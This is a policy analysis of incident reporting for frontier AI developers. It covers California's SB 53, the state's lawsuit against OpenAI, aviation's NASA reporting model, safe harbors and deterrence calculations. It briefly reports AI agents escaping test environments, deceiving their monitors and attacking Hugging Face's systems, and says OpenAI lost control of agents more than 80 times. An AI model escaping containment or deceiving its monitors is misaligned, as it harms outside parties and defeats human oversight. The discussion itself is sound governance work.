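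The 5% figure is an assumption, and it is much too low for an attack that the victim announces, like the one on Hugging Face. It could be too high for a model that deceived its monitors inside the company and harmed nobody outside. SB 53's whistleblower protections should raise the chance of detection somewhat. Many companies will also report simply because the law requires it, as most sponsors of clinical trials do. But at the hearing in August, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

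### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The state alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under strict control while ignoring or missing signs that its agents had escaped. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". A broken safety promise can therefore create liability under an ordinary consumer law as well as under SB 53.

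The potential penalties are also much larger. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading message. If a court found 100,000 violations, the penalty could reach $250 million per defendant.

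OpenAI made the breach public even though, according to state officials, California's incident rule didn't require a report. The state then sued. Its main complaint is about how OpenAI ran its tests and what it had said about them, so the suit is not clearly a penalty for disclosure. Hugging Face had also announced the attack before OpenAI did. According to the state, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The state accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation by refusing to provide details of the rest.

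A company deciding whether to report its next incident could see those numbers as a reason either to report it or to withhold it. OpenAI might have been in a stronger position if it had disclosed all 80. But OpenAI supplied the figure of 80 itself, and the state is now using it in court.

SB 53 wouldn't have prevented that use even if OpenAI had filed formal reports. The law exempts incident reports from public records requests, but the attorney general and the Office of Emergency Services can share them with other state agencies and the federal government, and the law doesn't bar their use in enforcement. The federal law on cyber incidents, by contrast, largely stops regulators from using a company's report against it. In Illinois, incident reports will go directly to the attorney general, the only official who can enforce the state's law.

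### How aviation gets pilots to report mistakes

The best-known system for encouraging reports of near misses is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. It grew out of an avoidable crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake in the same place. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

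The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the following year. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA knows a lot about aircraft but has no power to punish pilots.

A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or flight attendant sends NASA a description of what went wrong. NASA's analysts may call the reporter for more details. They then remove identifying information from the account, return the identifying part of the form to the reporter, and add the anonymous account to a public database. If they see an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway marking, they alert the people who can fix it.

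The FAA can't use the reports in enforcement. If it learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record the violation, but it waives any fine or license suspension for a person who meets these conditions:

- the violation was inadvertent
- it didn't involve a crime or an accident, or show a lack of competence
- the FAA hasn't found the person to have committed another violation in the past five years
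- the person sent NASA a report within ten days.

This arrangement changes the decision to self-report. Unlike a factory's report to EPA, a pilot's report to NASA doesn't alert the regulator to the mistake, and it removes the punishment if the FAA discovers the mistake anyway. The pilot does better to report whenever

h ≤ p × f,

where h is now little more than the time it takes to fill in a form. Suppose a suspension would cost the pilot $20,000 in lost pay, and the chance of getting caught is 2%. Reporting is worth up to $400 of the pilot's time.

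NASA has received more than two million reports and says it has never revealed a reporter's identity. This record doesn't show how many accidents the system has prevented, because flying has become safer for many other reasons. NASA also cautions that the number of reports can't show how often a problem occurs. People choose what to report, and some may report trivial lapses just to protect themselves.

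### What would and wouldn't work for AI

Models from four developers broke out of Irregular's tests. If the first developer to notice had been able to warn the others through a neutral body, some of the later break-ins might not have happened.

But anonymity would be harder to provide for AI developers than for pilots, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots and only a handful of frontier developers. A report that hundreds of agents had attacked a company that hosts AI models would identify OpenAI even without naming it. California will face this problem with the anonymized incident summaries that SB 53 requires every year from January 2027. If the state reviews only two or three incidents a year, readers may easily guess which developers were involved.

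Reports from individual employees might be easier to protect. An engineer could tell a neutral body about a flaw in a testing tool without naming their employer, and several developers may well use the same tool.

Pilots also report mostly their own mistakes, whereas an AI developer's failures can result from decisions by managers who wanted to save time or money. A separate FAA program covers violations by airlines, which can avoid a fine if they promptly disclose a violation and fix it. In 2007 Southwest Airlines used the program to disclose that it had missed required inspections for cracks on 46 planes. It then kept flying the planes, and an FAA supervisor who was close to the airline let it do so. Two FAA inspectors told Congress the next year, and in 2009 Southwest agreed to pay $7.5 million.

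An amnesty for companies needs a regulator willing to check that they have fixed the problem. For AI, that would mean inspecting a developer's testing environment after a report instead of accepting the developer's assurance that the environment is now secure.

### Safe harbors for AI developers

In September 2026 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group, recommended trying out safe harbors to encourage candid, early reporting. This was one of seven recommendations in its *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Others would require developers to report near misses, including those during training, testing and internal use, and require independent investigations of serious cases.

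Two of GovAI's less prominent proposals could matter just as much: more reliable ways to trace an AI agent's actions to whoever is responsible, and rules on which data developers must preserve. Both would make it easier to discover an incident that a developer had kept quiet, which raises p in the self-reporting condition. They would complement a safe harbor, which reduces the harm a developer faces from reporting.

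*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, an earlier proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also suggested protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary version, it suggested that developers pay a deposit at the start and get it back gradually if they participate in good faith. A developer that stopped reporting could then lose the rest of its deposit, but a secretive developer could decline to join.

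The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would offer a much bigger reward. It would make developers immune from many civil lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses their AI product and a client suffers harm. In return, developers would have to publish a model card and the main instructions that govern the model's behavior, and explain the product's known limits and failures to professionals. They would have to update this information within 30 days of discovering a significant new way the product can fail. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness or fraud. Congress hasn't passed the bill.

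| Arrangement | What the developer discloses | What it gets in return | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI's safe harbor pilots | Candid, early reports of incidents | Legal protection, to be tested on a small scale | Possibly regulators and plaintiffs, depending on its scope |
| RISE Act | Public documentation, including known failures | Immunity from many lawsuits over professional use | Clients who suffer harm, and the professionals they sue instead |
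| Federal reporting process announced in October 2026 | Immediate notice of incidents | No protection announced so far | The developer that reports |

The RISE Act would discourage developers from hiding known failures, because a developer that hid one could lose its immunity. But under the Act, a patient harmed by a doctor who relied on a faulty AI diagnosis could sue only the doctor, and might lose if the doctor had acted reasonably. GovAI's pilots could be much narrower, for example by protecting the report itself while leaving the developer liable for the harm. A pilot would also be easier to end if developers abused it.

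Neither the RISE Act nor a safe harbor for the report would have protected OpenAI much after the Hugging Face breach. The RISE Act covers professionals' use of a product, not attacks on outsiders. A safe harbor would have kept OpenAI's account out of court, but Hugging Face had its own records of the attack.

### The federal reporting process

After Anthropic reported its models' visa applications, the federal Super Intelligence Force told developers on October 9 to report such incidents. It called reporting a national security obligation but gave no enforcement mechanism or penalty, according to Aydogan (2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).

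A few days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report incidents, Hoefer writes. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary recommendations for preparing for and responding to incidents during training. At the end of November the task force was still discussing how developers should share information, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026).

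This is nearly the opposite of the aviation system. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission helps lead the task force while his agency investigates OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers have little reason to regard the task force as a neutral recipient. The government has announced no limit on how it may use the reports. As far as outsiders can tell, a developer that does not report faces no specific penalty. The final process may well be better, but the announced terms mainly affect developers that are already inclined to cooperate.

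State law could eventually supply a penalty for breaking a federal reporting standard. SB 53 allows California to accept compliance with a federal standard instead of its own, if the federal standard is at least roughly as strict. A developer that chose this option and then broke the federal standard would also break California's law. Wilson Sonsini notes that New York's law has a similar provision for incident reporting, while Illinois will also expect a federal standard to match its rules on risk assessments and audits. The firm calls these provisions safe harbors, but they only spare developers from following two sets of rules. They don't protect a developer from lawsuits over what it reports.

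### Does protection weaken deterrence?

If developers can avoid punishment by confessing, they may take less care to avoid incidents. How serious this problem is depends on how much deterrence there was to begin with. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, a regulator can leave deterrence unchanged by charging self-reporters about what they would have expected to pay by staying silent. With a $1 million fine and a 5% chance of detection, that's $50,000. Waiving even this charge would do little to make a large developer less careful, because the amount is so small.

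A complete waiver would weaken deterrence more in the EU. At the same 5% chance of detection, waiving a $600 million fine would remove an expected fine of $30 million, so a partial discount makes more sense there.

As in aviation, a waiver should also exclude deliberate violations, crimes and repeated failures. It shouldn't prevent victims from seeking compensation. Hugging Face had to repair its systems no matter how promptly OpenAI disclosed the incident, and a developer that expects to pay for such damage still has a reason to prevent it.

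### Does confidentiality keep the public in the dark?

Mandatory confidential reporting can reduce what the public learns. If California had received confidential reports on all 80 of OpenAI's incidents, officials would have known more, but the public might have known less, because OpenAI could have cited those reports as a reason not to publish anything itself. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from developers, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, a list that doesn't include the mandatory reporting systems.

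Even a published investigation can leave out important questions. When METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach, they agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, according to Mission Local. Because OpenAI had chosen to let them investigate, it could set the terms. A developer would find it much harder to restrict a required investigation by an independent body.

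Confidentiality is easiest to defend when an incident affects nobody outside the company. If a model tries to escape a test environment and fails, other developers need to know how it tried, but the public doesn't need to take any precautions. If a model gets into someone else's systems, the owner needs to know immediately, and other people may need to know soon afterward.

### Small firms and free speech

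The three state laws largely avoid burdening small companies, which critics also cite as a problem with disclosure rules. Training a model with over 10²⁶ operations costs at least tens of millions of dollars, and most duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's annual revenue.

Complying with rules about safeguards could cost developers much more than complying with rules about disclosure. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI described its stronger security for training and testing as "substantial engineering work". If California required similar monitoring of every frontier developer, as OpenAI proposes, OpenAI could absorb the cost more easily than a smaller rival. This is a reason to keep the duty to report an incident separate from expensive technical requirements, though it doesn't justify exempting dangerous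 models.

In the United States, disclosure rules can also conflict with the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. Courts are more likely to uphold rules that require purely factual and uncontroversial information about a company's own products. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they handled content such as hate speech and misinformation. The court reasoned that the law made companies express opinions on controversial subjects.

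By that standard, requiring developers to disclose the date of an incident or the result of a test should be fairly safe. Requiring a developer to publish its opinion on whether AI threatens humanity would be riskier. SB 53's frameworks probably fall between these cases, because the state requires a company to describe its safety practices but lets the company choose them. A confidential report to a regulator raises fewer free speech concerns than a statement the company has to publish under its own name.

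### Matching the rule to the information

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, warned in a May 2026 brief that people often confuse information sharing, incident reporting and incident response (Frontier Model Forum, 2026). The group treats the three as complementary tools, but warns that a mechanism designed for one can work badly for the others. Disclosure rules in general have the same problem, since a rule that suits test results would work badly for near misses.

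| Information | Main audience | Treatment of a developer that discloses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard facts about every frontier model | The public | No special protection, because competitors publish the same facts |
| Near misses | A neutral body that shares the lessons | No use of the report in enforcement |
| Incidents that affect outsiders | Victims and regulators first, then the public | Tolerance for honest early mistakes, but liability for the harm |
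| Reportable incidents that a developer hides | Regulators and courts | No protection, and a substantial fine |

Requiring the same minimum content in every large developer's framework would address the disadvantage of publishing a detailed one. Legislators could require each developer to name the dangerous abilities it tests for, the test result that would trigger extra safeguards, and what those safeguards are. A framework too vague to include these details would break the law, just as leading journals stopped publishing trials that had no registered outcome. If a developer promised more than the minimum and broke that extra promise, the law could require a public explanation instead of a fine, so developers would have less reason to delete their more ambitious promises.

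Who receives reports of near misses matters at least as much as the legal protection for reporting them. Developers would be more likely to report near misses to a body that, like NASA, has technical expertise and no enforcement powers than to an attorney general. That body should be able to warn other developers within days, without waiting for an annual summary.

Public incident reports need some tolerance for early errors, as reports of cyberattacks do. SB 53 already lets developers amend an incident report after filing it. Stating explicitly that a prompt correction isn't evidence of deception would also help.

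These rules and protections will not work well if hiding an incident still costs a developer less than reporting it. Suppose reporting costs $500,000 that the developer could avoid by hiding the incident. If the chance of detection is 5%, the fine must exceed $10 million for reporting to cost less. The maximum fine in SB 53 was $10 million before the late amendments. If audits, preserved records and better tracing of agents raised the chance of detection to 25%, the fine would only have to exceed $2 million.
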